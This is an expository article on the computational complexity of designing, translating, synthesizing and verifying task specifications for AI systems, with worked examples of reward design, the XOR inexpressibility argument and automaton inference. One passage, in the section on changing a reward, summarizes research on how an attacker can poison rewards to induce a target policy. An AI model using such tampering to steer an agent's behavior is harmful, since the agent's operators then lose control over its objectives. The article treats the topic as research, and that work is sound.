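# The computational complexity of verifying and synthesizing task specifications for AI systems

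## Specification problems and what it means for one to be hard

A task specification is a formal statement of what an AI system should do. It may be a reward function that scores each step, a logical formula about whole runs, a set of constraints, or a set of acceptable policies. Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Applying it to specifications gives exact answers about how hard it is to write a specification that captures what people want, convert one kind of specification into another, find behavior that meets a specification, and check behavior that someone else has supplied. Checking matters most to an overseer, a person or limited program that must judge whether a more capable system meets its specification.

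### The model: states, policies and values

Most theorems in this area concern a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and usually a reward. At each step the agent observes the current state s and picks an action a. The process then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The next state depends only on the current state and action.

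A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, while a history-dependent one may use the past as well. A deterministic policy never randomizes. The value of a policy from a starting state is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ the reward on the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 100.

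The running example is a delivery robot in a hospital with 10 rooms and 20 doors. Staff open and shut the doors, which the model treats as random. In each step the robot either goes through an open door into a neighboring room or waits. The specification is that the robot must stay out of one ward and keep returning to the pharmacy for as long as it runs. A state consists of the robot's room and whether each door is open or shut, so a deterministic stationary policy is a table with one move for each state.

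A designer might try to express the same wish as a reward of 1 whenever the robot arrives at the pharmacy, with discount factor γ = 0.9. On a single trip from a storeroom with every door open, the way through the ward takes two moves and the way around it takes five. Arriving on the second move is worth 0.9 and arriving on the fifth is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so the policy with the highest value cuts through the ward. A penalty for entering the ward fixes this only if it exceeds about 0.24. With a penalty of 0.2, the reward looks sensible but still favors the route through the ward.

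### Four problems

Constructing a specification means using information about what people want, such as a set of acceptable policies or recordings of good runs, to find a reward or formula that captures it. Getting the ward penalty right is a small example. Translation means turning a finished specification into an equivalent one in another language. An engineer might need this if the robot's requirements are written as a logical formula but the engineer's software accepts only rewards.

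Synthesis is the problem of finding a policy that meets a given specification in a given model, or reporting that none exists. For example, no such policy exists if it must reach the pharmacy without leaving the ward and the only door to the pharmacy leads out of the ward. (Writers also speak of synthesizing a reward function, which is the construction problem.) Verification is the problem of deciding whether a given policy meets the specification in the model.

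How much computation it takes to verify a policy depends on the model, the specification, and how the policy is written down. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use Sudoku to make the usual point that checking a solution is easier than finding one: solving the puzzle can be painstaking, while checking a completed grid takes seconds. But a completed Sudoku is only 81 digits, whereas a policy is a rule for every situation that may come up, and the robot's policy has to work under every pattern of doors and on runs that never end.

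### Explicit and succinct models

The robot can be in any of 10 rooms, and each of the 20 doors can be open or shut, so this fairly small building has 10 × 2^20 = 10,485,760 possible states.

An explicit model lists every state and its transition probabilities. A succinct model describes the states with variables or a program. For the hospital, this takes one variable for the room, one yes-or-no variable per door, a floor plan, and a short rule for how each door behaves, all of which fit on a page. A twenty-first door would add one line to this description but double the number of states.

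*P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017), a survey of complexity theory, gives the field's definition of a polynomial algorithm as one whose number of steps is at most the length of the input raised to some fixed power. An algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states is therefore polynomial when the input is the explicit model, which lists every state, but exponential when the input is a page that describes the states compactly. The table gives running times on a machine that performs a billion steps a second, for algorithms that take N, N² or N³ steps, where N is the number of states.

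| Doors | States (N) | N steps | N² steps | N³ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.5 million | 0.01 seconds | 31 hours | 36,500 years |
| 30 | 10.7 billion | 11 seconds | 3,700 years | 39 trillion years |
| 40 | 11 trillion | 3 hours | 3.8 billion years | about 4 × 10^22 years |

So an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states may or may not be practical. Complexity theorists deliberately use the same effect in a technique called padding, which Aaronson uses to relate small complexity classes to large ones. They append an exponentially long string of zeros to every input of a problem that needs exponential time. The computation is then fast relative to the input's length, but it takes as much work as before. Listing every state of a system that has a one-page description similarly lengthens the input, which can make an algorithm look fast without reducing its work.

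A program with one kilobyte of memory has up to 2^8192 states, too many to list. Anyone reasoning about such a system has to work from a succinct description of it, so hardness should be measured relative to that description.

### Reductions and complexity classes

A complexity class is a set of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer within a given limit on time or memory. In the table, n is the length of the input and p(n) is any polynomial in n.

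| Class | What puts a question in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm answers it in time p(n) | With the doors as they stand now, is there a route from room 2 to room 7? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a proof of length p(n) that a program can check in polynomial time | Does this social network contain k people who are all friends with each other? |
| coNP | Every "no" has such a proof | Is this network free of any such group? |
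| PSPACE | An algorithm answers it with p(n) bits of memory, however long it takes | Can White force a win in chess on an n × n board, with a polynomial limit on moves? |
| EXPTIME | An algorithm answers it in time 2^p(n) | The same chess question with no limit on moves |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof of length 2^p(n) that a program can check in time 2^p(n) | A short program describes a map with 2^n countries. Do three colors suffice to keep neighbors different? |
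| EXPSPACE | An algorithm answers it with 2^p(n) bits of memory | Do two text-search patterns, with a shorthand for "this part twice", match the same strings? |
| 2EXPTIME | An algorithm answers it in time 2^(2^p(n)) | Does this program of length n halt within 2^(2^n) steps? |
| Undecidable | No algorithm that always halts answers it correctly | Does this program ever halt? |

NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", though it is often misread as "non-polynomial", and every problem in P is also in NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow illustrates NP in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed list by looking up each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

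A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another. Suppose a mapmaker wants to color 50 countries with three colors so that no neighbors match, but only has a program for satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. The mapmaker can write a formula with three variables per country, one each for whether it is red, green or blue. One clause per country requires at least one of its variables to be true, and three clauses per border forbid the two neighbors to share red, green or blue. With 120 borders, the formula has 150 variables and 410 clauses, and it has a solution exactly when the map has a coloring. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore give a fast method for map coloring, and in this sense satisfiability is at least as hard as map coloring. To show that a new problem is hard, one translates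 a known hard problem into the new one, not the other way around.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The Cook–Levin theorem of the early 1970s shows that satisfiability is NP-complete, even when each clause has at most three parts. Every NP problem has, by definition, a checking program that runs in polynomial time. The reduction turns a run of that program into a circuit of logic gates, introduces a variable for each gate, and adds clauses that force each gate's output to match its inputs. For example, an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes three clauses: "a or not c", "b or not c", and "not a or not b or c". The resulting formula has a solution exactly when the checker would accept some proof. In 1972 Richard Karp proved several other well-known problems NP-complete, including the one about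 mutual friends, and many thousands are now known.

coNP turns this around. To refute the claim that a network contains no group of 300 mutual friends, it is enough to produce one. To confirm the claim there seems to be nothing short to show. Statements that something never happens often have this lopsided form. Games are worse in both directions: a proof that White wins has to include an answer to every possible line of play by Black, so even a "yes" has no evident short proof.

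The classes contain only yes-or-no questions, whereas synthesis has to produce an object. For NP-complete problems, as Aaronson explains, a fast way to decide whether solutions exist also gives a fast way to find one. The method is to ask whether there is a solution whose first bit is 0, fix that bit according to the answer, and repeat for the next bit, so a 1,000-bit solution takes about 1,000 questions. Finding an optimal solution reduces to the same kind of question by binary search on the objective value. Certifying that a given solution is optimal presumably falls outside NP, because the solution alone does not show that no better one exists.

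### Which separations have proofs

The halting problem is the standard example of an undecidable problem. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a program halts when it receives its own text as input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program, runs H on it, and loops forever if H outputs "halts" but stops if H outputs "loops". When D receives its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

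The same argument with a time limit shows that P is smaller than EXPTIME. Let D be a program that takes another program's text as input, runs that program on its own text for at most 2^n steps, where n is the length of the text, and then returns the opposite answer. D finishes in exponential time. No polynomial-time program can match D on every input, because D gives the opposite answer on that program's own text. If the text is too short for 2^n to exceed the program's running time, adding blank lines makes it long enough. Similar arguments show that EXPTIME is smaller than 2EXPTIME, NP is smaller than NEXP, and PSPACE is smaller than EXPSPACE.

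What these arguments compare is more of a resource with less of the same resource. They are silent on finding against checking, or time against memory, and every step in the chain of classes involves one of those comparisons:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME ⊆ NEXP ⊆ EXPSPACE ⊆ 2EXPTIME

coNP also sits between P and PSPACE. The inclusion of PSPACE in EXPTIME follows from the count that gave the hospital its millions of states: a machine with p(n) bits of memory has only 2^p(n) configurations, so after that many steps it has either stopped or begun to repeat itself. Nobody has proved any single link in the chain to be strict. Since P differs from EXPTIME, at least one of the first three must be, but which one remains unknown. Even PSPACE ≠ NEXP, two links apart, is something that complexity theorists only believe, as Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes.

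Hardness theorems therefore differ in whether they depend on unproven assumptions. An EXPTIME-complete problem, such as chess on an n × n board with no move limit, provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. An NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem has none only if its class is larger than P, which has not been proven.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Most computer scientists expect the classes to differ; in polls by William Gasarch that Aaronson cites, P ≠ NP led by 61 to 9 in 2002 and by 126 to 9 in 2012. The question has drawn new attention because AI systems have settled so many related questions. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP for computations that use only additions and multiplications. After that news, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in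 P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it to 95% when the two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about satisfiability.

Experts disagree about how close a proof settling P versus NP is. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he now feels one is "not far". Eight days later, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that he did not expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine", because nobody has a good approach to ruling out every efficient algorithm at once. Several of his colleagues' similar predictions have failed this year, so his forecast deserves less weight than his description of the obstacle. A proof of P ≠ NP would only remove a condition that most researchers already take for granted. A proof of P = NP would change far more, though possibly only in theory, since the algorithm might be too slow to use. Neither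 proof would affect the theorems about EXPTIME.

### Worst cases, samples and approximation

These classes describe difficulty on the hardest input of each length, as the length grows. Instances that arise in practice may be much easier. In *AI and Intro Theory*, Fortnow (2025) tells students that NP-completeness used to be a reason to give up and is now a reason to try other tools, because modern solvers handle many practical cases of satisfiability and route planning. By November 2026, in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) was asking what P = NP would still make possible apart from breaking codes. Codes are a substantial exception because cryptographers deliberately choose hard instances, and anyone else with a reason to hide something could do the same.

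Computation time also differs from the number of samples a learner needs. Suppose the robot's designers do not know how often a certain door is open and want to estimate the frequency to within 0.05, with at most a 5% chance of a larger error. A standard bound gives ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²), or 738 independent observations. Estimating the frequencies for all 20 doors at once takes 1,337. The arithmetic is trivial, and most of the effort goes into observing the doors. A problem is PAC-learnable (for "probably approximately correct") when a fixed formula like this bounds in advance the number of samples needed for a chosen error and failure probability.

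In chess, by contrast, the rules are fully known, so a player needs no samples and the whole difficulty is computation. In a typical cipher, a few intercepted messages may determine the key completely even though finding it is infeasible. A small sample bound therefore doesn't guarantee a fast algorithm. But a problem that needs exponentially many samples also needs exponential time, because an algorithm has to read its samples.

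Accepting an approximate answer makes some problems much easier but doesn't help with others. If every clause in a formula joins three different variables, setting each variable by a coin flip satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average, since a clause fails only when all three of its parts are false. Guaranteeing any fixed improvement on seven eighths is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once. Results of this kind go back to the PCP theorem of the 1990s, and they became much broader in October 2026, when OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the proof implies that for a whole range of optimization problems, it is NP-hard to improve even slightly on the approximation that one standard method delivers.

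In an MDP, discounting makes a policy's value easy to approximate. If no reward exceeds 1 in size and γ = 0.99, everything after the first 917 steps changes the total by less than 0.01, so the calculation can stop there. The requirement that the robot keep returning to the pharmacy has no such cutoff. A robot that made its rounds for 917 steps and then parked in a corridor for good would violate the specification, but its first 917 steps would look the same as those of a robot that complied.

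## Constructing a reward function from acceptable behaviors

The hospital robot's designer guessed a ward penalty of 0.2 and got a robot that cuts through the ward. A more careful designer could first write down which policies are acceptable, then look for a reward function that makes exactly those policies optimal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) worked out when such a reward function exists and how much computation it takes to find one. They studied Markov rewards, which depend on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but never on earlier history.

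### What it means for a reward to capture a task

Abel and colleagues let the designer state a task in one of three forms. The simplest is a set of acceptable deterministic, stationary policies. A designer with more detailed preferences can give a partial ordering of policies, for instance that going around the ward is better than waiting in the storeroom and waiting is better than cutting through the ward, leaving other policies unranked. The designer can also order trajectories, or runs of a fixed number of steps. This form suits an instruction such as "reach the pharmacy within thirty steps, or failing that the nurses' desk within twenty".

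A reward function realizes a task when the values it produces from the starting state match the task. If the task is an ordering, whatever ranks higher must have a higher value. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, the strict version requires every acceptable policy to be optimal and every other policy to be suboptimal. The loose version lets acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

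A single acceptable policy is easy to capture with a reward function that gives 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise, because the policy then earns the maximum on every step. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, likewise note that some Markov reward makes any desired behavior optimal. The one exception is trivial. If two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, they have the same value under every reward, so no reward can rank one above the other. Larger sets of acceptable policies can be impossible to capture for nontrivial reasons.

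### A task that no reward expresses

A simpler robot shuttles between a storeroom and a nurses' desk, one stop per step, starting at the storeroom. At each stop it either recharges (action 1) or skips recharging (action 2), and this choice doesn't affect where it goes next. It has four deterministic policies: 11 always recharges, 22 never does, 12 recharges only at the storeroom, and 21 recharges only at the desk. The hospital wants it to recharge at exactly one of the two stops, because with no recharging the battery runs flat, and with recharging at both stops the robot occupies sockets that other machines need. Only 12 and 21 are therefore acceptable. This example adds a hospital setting to the exclusive-or (XOR) example of Abel and colleagues.

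Let A be the discounted number of visits to the storeroom, 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), and B the same for the desk, γ/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9 these are 5.26 and 4.74. Write x₁ and x₂ for the rewards of the two actions at the storeroom, and y₁ and y₂ for those at the desk. Then:

V(11) = Ax₁ + By₁  
V(22) = Ax₂ + By₂  
V(12) = Ax₁ + By₂  
V(21) = Ax₂ + By₁

The first two lines add up to the same four terms as the last two, so V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22) for any rewards. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. So no Markov reward realizes the task, even in the loose sense.

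The identity relies on the robot's choices not affecting its route, but in the strict version the conclusion holds more generally. If 12 and 21 are both optimal, then both actions are optimal at every stop where the robot faces the choice, and an agent can combine optimal actions freely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that a policy is optimal exactly when it gives probability only to optimal actions in each state. So when every policy visits every state, any set that a reward can strictly realize can be written as a menu of allowed actions for each state. Conversely, a reward of 0 for actions on the menu and −1 for the rest realizes any menu. "Recharge at exactly one stop" can't be written as a menu, because what is allowed at the desk depends on what the robot does at the storeroom.

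"Recharge at one stop or more" isn't a menu either, so it fails in the strict sense, because any reward that makes policies 11, 12 and 21 optimal also makes 22 optimal. But it works in the loose sense. A reward of 1 per recharge gives those three policies values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and gives 22 a value of 0.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reports a theorem by Bowling and colleagues that a Markov reward can represent exactly those preferences that satisfy five axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility, and the fifth is about how preferences respond to an extra step of delay. As *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) notes, tasks like XOR break the independence axiom, which says that mixing the same lottery into two options must not reverse a preference between them. A coin flip between 12 and 21 produces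 the same average visits and actions as a coin flip between 11 and 22. Anyone who prefers both 12 and 21 to both 11 and 22 would therefore, by independence, have to prefer that mixture to itself.

A designer who may change the state can avoid this problem by recording whether the robot recharged at its last stop. A reward for doing the opposite at the current stop then makes the robot alternate, so it recharges at only one of the two stops. This enlarges the state space, and rewards that depend on the whole history have many more cases to cover as the history grows.

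### The reward-design algorithm

The algorithm of Abel and colleagues for sets of acceptable policies uses the same linearity that rules out XOR. For a given policy, let ρ(s, a) be the discounted number of times it takes action a in state s:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The policy's value is then the sum of ρ(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions. The visit counts ρ don't depend on the rewards, so "this policy beats that one" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, which optimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, takes polynomial time. The steps for the strict version are:

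1. List the fringe, which consists of every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute ρ for each acceptable policy and each fringe policy by solving a system of linear equations.
3. Set up a linear program whose unknowns are the rewards R(s, a) and a margin ε. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value, and each fringe policy to fall short of that value by at least ε. Keep every reward between −1 and 1, since otherwise doubling the rewards would double the margin without end.
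4. Maximize ε. If the result is positive, return the rewards. If it is zero, report that no reward realizes the task.

For the loose version, drop the equalities and require every acceptable policy to beat every fringe policy by ε.

Suppose the hospital wants the shuttling robot to recharge at the storeroom and doesn't care what it does at the desk. The acceptable policies are 11 and 12, and the fringe is 21 and 22. The equality forces y₁ = y₂, and the inequalities become Ax₂ + ε ≤ Ax₁. Setting x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 gives the largest margin, 2A, or about 10.5. For the XOR task, the fringe is 11 and 22. The constraints require V(11) + ε ≤ V(12) and V(22) + ε ≤ V(21), and adding them gives 2ε ≤ V(12) + V(21) − V(11) − V(22) = 0. The largest possible margin is zero, so the algorithm correctly reports failure.

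Step 3 can ignore all the unacceptable policies outside the fringe because of a form of the policy improvement theorem. Let π* be a policy that is optimal from every state. If another policy does worse than π* from some state, then there is a state where switching to π*'s action raises that state's value without lowering any other state's. Repeating this turns any policy into π* one state at a time, without ever lowering the value from the starting state.

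If the linear program finds rewards with a positive margin, π* must be acceptable. Otherwise, the path from an acceptable policy to π* would leave the acceptable set, and the first policy outside it would be a fringe policy at least as good as the acceptable policy just before it, which the constraints forbid. Every unacceptable policy is also worse than every acceptable one. The last unacceptable policy on its path to π* is a fringe policy, which the constraints make worse than every acceptable policy, and the policy at the start of the path is no better than that fringe policy. The program finds a solution whenever one exists, because its constraints are a subset of those the task imposes.

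Orderings need no such argument. Each stated comparison becomes one inequality, and for trajectories the counts come straight from the listed steps.

### What the input has to list

Abel and colleagues conclude that reward design takes polynomial time for all three kinds of task. The polynomial is in the length of the input, and the input spells out the task policy by policy or comparison by comparison. With 20 states, 4 actions and 100 acceptable policies, the fringe has at most 20 × 3 × 100 = 6,000 policies and the linear program has 81 unknowns, which is a small job for a laptop. (The paper's appendix gives a smaller bound on the fringe that leaves out the number of states. The corrected bound is still polynomial.)

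But as with explicit models, the algorithm is fast only relative to the length of its input, and a simple prohibition can make the list of acceptable policies very long. An environment with 20 states and 4 actions has 4^20 deterministic policies, about 1.1 × 10^12. The rule "never take action 4 in state 7" excludes a quarter of them and leaves 825 billion, which take up about 4 terabytes at 5 bytes per policy. The rule itself fits on one line, and so does a reward function for it: −1 for taking action 4 in state 7, and 0 for everything else.

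Menus of allowed actions avoid the long list, and finding the reward for a menu requires no extra computation, but other problems involving menus are hard. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) considers a designer who knows the transition probabilities only to within a range. Deciding whether a policy is safe under every model in that range is coNP-hard, even when each menu contains a single action. Choosing safe menus with the largest weighted count of allowed actions is NP-hard even for one known model.

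### Rewards with only two values

The polynomial-time algorithm also needs rewards that can take any numerical value. People often give feedback on a coarser scale, such as thumbs up or down. Abel and colleagues prove that a two-valued version of the problem is NP-hard. The input is an environment with rational transition probabilities and a list of comparisons of the form "policy x has a lower value than policy y". The question is whether some reward that assigns 0 or 1 to each next state satisfies every comparison.

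Their reduction starts from a restricted form of satisfiability in which each clause has three variables, either all plain or all negated. The mapmaker's formula for 50 countries and 120 borders almost has this form (its border clauses have only two variables), and the same construction works on it. The agent makes a single choice, in the starting state. Each action leads at random to one of a few final states, so comparing two policies means comparing the average rewards of the final states they lead to.

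- Two special actions, "lose" and "win", each lead to a final state of their own. Requiring lose to rank below win forces their rewards to be 0 and 1.
- A variable such as "France is red" gets a "true" state and a "false" state, and an action that leads to either with probability ½. Requiring this action to rank strictly between lose and win forces exactly one of the two states to have reward 1.
- For "France is red or green or blue", an action leads to the three "true" states with equal probability and must beat lose. At least one of the three must then have reward 1.
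- For "France and Spain are not both red", an action leads to the two "true" states and must rank below win. At least one of them must then have reward 0.

Encoding the whole map takes 562 actions, 302 final states and 711 comparisons, and any 0–1 reward that satisfies the comparisons gives a coloring of the map. The problem becomes easy if fractional rewards are allowed, because giving every "true" and "false" state a reward of ½ satisfies all 711 comparisons, whether or not the map has a coloring.

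This hardness result applies to coarse reward scales and mostly doesn't affect ordinary computer arithmetic. Rounding the linear program's rewards to the nearest 0.001 changes any policy's value by at most 0.0005/(1 − γ), which is 0.05 when γ = 0.99. At that γ, rounding preserves the order of any two policies whose values differ by more than 0.1, but it may break exact ties.

### One reward for several environments

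A designer may not know which building the robot will work in. If the candidate buildings share the same states and actions, the designer can put the inequalities from all of them into one linear program, which can still be solved in polynomial time. However, there may be no single reward that suits all the buildings, even if each has a suitable reward of its own.

Abel and colleagues give an example with two buildings, each with two rooms, where a robot should take action 1 in room 1 and action 2 in room 2. In the first building, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch rooms", so a compliant robot settles in room 1. A reward of 1 for room 1 and −1 for room 2 realizes the task. In the second building, the effects of the two actions are swapped, so a compliant robot settles in room 2 and the reward has to favor room 2.

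The example assumes that rewards depend only on the state. Rewarding the right action in each room would work in both buildings, and the paper only conjectures that similar failures exist for such richer rewards. In practice, people often reward outcomes because they can't name the right action in every state, and those rewards can fail in a different building. A ward penalty of 0.3 keeps the delivery robot out of the ward when the way around takes five moves. In a building where it takes twelve, the penalty would have to exceed 0.59, so the same robot would cut through.

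*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) makes the related point that tailoring a reward to the runs possible in one environment takes detailed knowledge of that environment, and that such rewards don't induce the same behavior in other environments. Learning the reward from feedback doesn't remove the problem. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds with the same features but different layouts, and finds that even unlimited feedback in one can leave the reward too ambiguous to work in the other.

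### Changing an existing reward as little as possible

Designers often begin with a reward that mostly works and want to stop a few bad actions without disturbing the rest. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem. The designer has an original reward and a list of admissible actions for each state, and must find a new reward under which every deterministic policy within ε of the best takes only admissible actions in the states it visits. The objective penalizes the new reward's Euclidean distance from the original.

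If an admissible policy exists, some reward function always works. The designer can pick an admissible policy, assign a large reward to its actions in the states it visits, and assign zero reward to everything else. But this discards the original reward function, which presumably reflected something people cared about.

Finding the minimum-cost change is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose cost is reasonably close to the minimum. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, for any fixed p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where a cost of ξ is enough from cases where every solution has a cost above ξ(|S||A|)^((1−p)/2), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For a model with 10,000 state-action pairs, the factor multiplying ξ approaches 100 as p approaches 0.

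The proof uses exact cover, the problem of choosing sets from a list of three-element sets so that each of 3k elements appears exactly once. The constructed environment has a state for each element, with one forbidden action and several permitted ones. Each permitted action leads to a state that represents one of the sets containing that element. Raising the reward in a set's state by 1 makes the permitted action leading there better than the forbidden one by the required margin, for all three of the set's elements. Another state limits the number of raises. Its forbidden action leads to the state of a randomly chosen set, so the value of that action becomes too high if the designer raises more than k rewards. If an exact cover exists, k raises of 1 solve the problem, and the new rewards are at a Euclidean distance of √k from the original ones. If none exists, the designer has to change rewards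 elsewhere, and the environment contains so many copies of the other relevant states that the distance is much larger.

Choosing which admissible policy to steer the agent toward is hard because there may be exponentially many. When the target is fixed, Banihashem and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that approximates the smallest change to the rewards. If actions don't affect where the agent goes next, the problem splits into an easy problem for each state. Research on attackers who tamper with rewards shows a similar divide between one target and many. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong et al., 2026) shows that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, a convex program with a positive-margin test decides whether an attacker can induce one target policy with small changes to the rewards. Candidate policies that visit different states need separate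 checks.

A limited budget can also make the problem hard. In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (2024), a principal has a fixed budget of bonuses to influence an agent that has its own rewards, and allocating that budget optimally is NP-hard. The principal faces a kind of knapsack problem because each change in the agent's behavior lowers the agent's own reward and raises the principal's, and the budget can compensate the agent for only some of these changes.

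These are worst-case results, and simple heuristics can still help. Banihashem and colleagues tested a local search that starts from the best-performing admissible policy and tries ruling out its actions one at a time. They scored solutions by the size of the reward change minus the agent's performance, so lower is better. In three small grid worlds, the search scored 1.59, 3.82 and 7.92, while simply steering the agent to the best-performing admissible policy scored 1.59, 14.96 and 9.46. The search never does worse than its starting point, but it isn't guaranteed to get near the optimum.

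### How often random tasks are expressible

Abel and colleagues also measured how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran their algorithm on each. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a randomly chosen transition function, and each set contained two policies. They then varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed.

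In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets. The loose version succeeded more often than the strict one, and the expressible share fell as the sets grew larger or their policies differed more. The menu argument explains much of this. Four states and three actions give 81 policies and 3,240 possible pairs. If every policy visits every state, a pair forms a menu only when its two policies differ in exactly one state, which is true of 324 pairs, or 10%. Pairs that differ in two or more states have the XOR problem. But people don't choose tasks at random, and many ordinary rules are prohibitions, which are menus, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a real designer would have a task that no reward function can express.

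A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a constructed reward. It used a standard 4-by-3 grid with a wall, a goal and a fire, where 35% of moves slip sideways. The acceptable set contained two very cautious policies, which move at right angles to the fire when next to it and rely on slips to make progress. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, for 250 episodes of 10 steps in each of 50 runs. With the constructed reward, the agent quickly learned one of the two acceptable policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its policy ended up slightly further from the acceptable ones.

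That comparison favors the constructed reward by design, because the score measures closeness to the policies the algorithm used to build that reward. It also shows the method's main limitation, which is that the designer had to know two complete solutions before constructing a reward that would teach an agent one of them.

### Rewards with several components

XOR becomes expressible if the reward is a vector and the task sets a minimum for each component. Miura gives a solution with two components. In the recharging example, each skipped recharge adds 1 to the first component and −1 to the second, and the minimums are 2 and −8, so the discounted number of skipped recharges must lie between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, that number is 0 for policy 11, 4.74 for 12, 5.26 for 21 and 10 for 22, so only 12 and 21 pass, as required.

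The visit counts ρ make each policy a point in space, and each component of the reward divides that space with a plane and keeps the points on one side. Deterministic policies are at the corners of the region of possible points, so a single plane can always cut off an unacceptable one. Miura concludes that vector rewards can express every set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy has the same visit counts as an unacceptable one. The construction needs at most one component per unacceptable policy, which can mean hundreds of billions of components with 20 states and 4 actions. Far fewer are often enough, but the paper gives no algorithm for finding a small number.

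The guarantee also covers only deterministic policies. Suppose a robot flips a coin on its first day and from then on either always recharges or never does. Its expected discounted number of skipped recharges is 5, so it satisfies both minimums, even though both of its possible behaviors are unacceptable.

Another option is to rank the components, so that the second matters only when the first is tied. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) characterizes the preferences that need such a reward. For example, a hospital might accept no increase in the chance of entering the ward, however small, for any number of extra deliveries. A single number can't represent this in general, because extra deliveries outweigh any finite penalty once the added risk is small enough. According to the paper, optimal policies for ranked rewards keep many convenient properties that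 they lose under constraints like Miura's. But ranking doesn't help with XOR, because the identity V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22) holds in each component separately, so the two acceptable policies still can't both rank above the two unacceptable ones.

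## Inferring a specification from examples

Often nobody can list the acceptable policies, and people can provide only examples, such as logs of past runs labeled good or bad, or recordings of a skilled operator doing the task. A learning algorithm then has to infer the specification from these examples.

### The smallest automaton that fits

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a program with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a run one symbol at a time, moves to a state that depends only on its current state and the symbol, and accepts the run if it ends in an accepting state. A DFA for the rule "stay out of the ward" needs only two states. It starts in an accepting state and moves permanently to a rejecting state when it reads "ward".

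The consistency problem is to decide, given a set of good runs, a set of bad runs and a number m, whether some automaton with at most m states accepts every good run and rejects every bad one. Without the limit m the problem is trivial, because an automaton that branches at every symbol can store the whole sample, but its classification of new runs would be arbitrary. Researchers therefore look for the smallest consistent automaton, assuming that a short rule that fits many runs is more likely to be the intended one.

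Gold and Angluin showed in 1978 that this problem is NP-hard. (Gold's construction was for Mealy machines, which produce an output at every transition. *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples* (2022) supplied a new proof for ordinary automata that read only two symbols.) A short reduction by Zhang, which Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) retell in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string*, starts from map coloring. Every country and every border becomes a symbol, and the sample is as follows:

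- The empty run is good, and every run that consists of a single country is bad.
- For the border between France and Spain, the run "France, border" is good and the run "Spain, border" is bad. Every other border gets a similar pair.

The mapmaker's 50 countries and 120 borders give 291 runs, and a four-state automaton fits them exactly when three colors are enough for the map. Suppose such an automaton exists. Its start state accepts because the empty run is good, so at most three states reject. Each country's symbol leads from the start to a rejecting state, which we can treat as the country's color. If France and Spain led to the same state, their border symbol would take both runs to the same next state, and the automaton could not accept one and reject the other. Neighbors therefore have different colors. Conversely, a three-coloring gives an automaton with an accepting start state and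 one rejecting state per color. The France–Spain border symbol leads from France's color back to the start and from Spain's color to itself.

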